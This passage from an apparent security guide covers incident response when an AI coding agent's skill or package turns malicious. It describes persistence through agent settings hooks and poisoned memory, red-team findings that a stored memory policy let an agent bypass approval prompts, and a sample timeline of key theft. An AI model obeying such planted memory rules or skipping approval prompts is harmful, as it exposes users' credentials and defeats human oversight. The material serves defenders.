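Settings files are the best-documented way for malware to survive the removal of a compromised package. The TanStack malware added a hook to the project's Claude Code settings that ran the malware again whenever the agent used a tool. It also added a VS Code task that ran when someone opened the folder. Uninstalling the package left both in place. If a developer had committed these files, colleagues would receive them the next time they pulled, and restoring the project from Git could bring them back after a clean-up.

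Saved memory can have a similar effect without any code, because a stored instruction can outlast the skill that put it there. Microsoft lists this among the risks of running OpenClaw without safeguards. It also reports that in red-team tests, where people attack a system to find its weaknesses, a policy stored in poisoned memory let an agent bypass approval prompts. These tests are evidence that the problem is real, but they don't measure how common it is.

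The safest response is to delete the agent's memory, although this also loses useful notes. If the team needs those notes, a person should read each entry and restore only those whose purpose they understand. The team should check scheduled tasks the same way, because one may download the skill again or repeat its instructions. The team has to finish this clean-up before anyone restarts the agent.

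### What agent logs can show

An investigator needs several records from before the incident:

| Record | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Installed add-ons, with versions and file hashes | Which machines had the malicious copy | Whether the agent used it |
| Tool descriptions as the host received them | Whether a server had changed its text | Whether the model followed it |
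| Tool calls with full arguments and results | What the agent did, and which data it passed on | Why it did so |
| Outbound connections | When data may have left, and for where | What an encrypted connection contained |

Connection logs can also look normal. The TanStack malware sent some stolen data through GitHub, which most build systems have to contact anyway.

A log of tool calls does not show which passage of the model's input led to each call, and the model does not record this either. If investigators ask the agent afterwards, its answer may be wrong or influenced by the same malicious text. They therefore also need the complete text that the model received before each call, including anything loaded from memory.

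They can then replay the session in a sandbox with fake keys, several times with the suspicious passage and several times without it. If the harmful call appears only when the passage is present, the passage is a likely cause. The test is much weaker if the developer has since updated the model.

These records contain source code and sometimes credentials, so the team should store them where neither the agent nor malware on its machine can read or alter them.

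### A timeline for the sample agent

Suppose the sample team's release skill updates itself to a malicious version, before the team has moved its cloud key or confined the agent.

| Time | Event or response | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:20 | During a release, the skill's script reads the cloud key and contacts an unknown server | Add-on inventory and network log |
| 10:22 | The agent saves a false "release rule" in its memory, and the script adds a hook to the project's settings | Copy of the memory, Git history |
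| 15:00 | A colleague updates the project and starts the agent, so the hook runs on a second laptop | Session log |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The registry removes the skill, but both laptops remain infected | Registry notice |
| 09:30 | The team warns all staff and disconnects the first laptop | Stops further theft and disarms a possible trap |
| 10:00 | The team copies the laptop's memory and disk | Cleaning would destroy evidence |
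| 10:40 | The team finds the hook in Git and disconnects the second laptop | A search for the skill alone would have missed it |
| 11:00 | The team revokes credentials from a clean machine | Both known laptops are offline |
| Afternoon | The team removes the hook from the repository, rebuilds both laptops, clears the agents' memory and reviews logs from Monday 10:20 | The attacker may have used the credentials elsewhere |

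The attacker could have used the cloud key for 24 hours and 40 minutes. Isolating and copying the laptops first caused only the last 90 minutes of that exposure.

The team has to revoke the cloud key, the model provider's key, SSH keys, and the tokens for the issue tracker and code repository on both laptops. It also has to revoke any publishing tokens and any secrets in environment variables or session histories, and disable any new keys or accounts that someone created with the stolen credentials. For temporary cloud tokens, it has to remove their permissions or wait for them to expire.

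The team probably won't be able to answer every question. The network log records that the script sent data but not which files it sent, so the team has to assume that the attacker has everything the script could read. If a service doesn't keep detailed logs, the team can't tell whether someone used the stolen credentials there. If the host did not save the model's full input, nobody can prove that the false rule came from the skill rather than from an issue the agent read the same morning.
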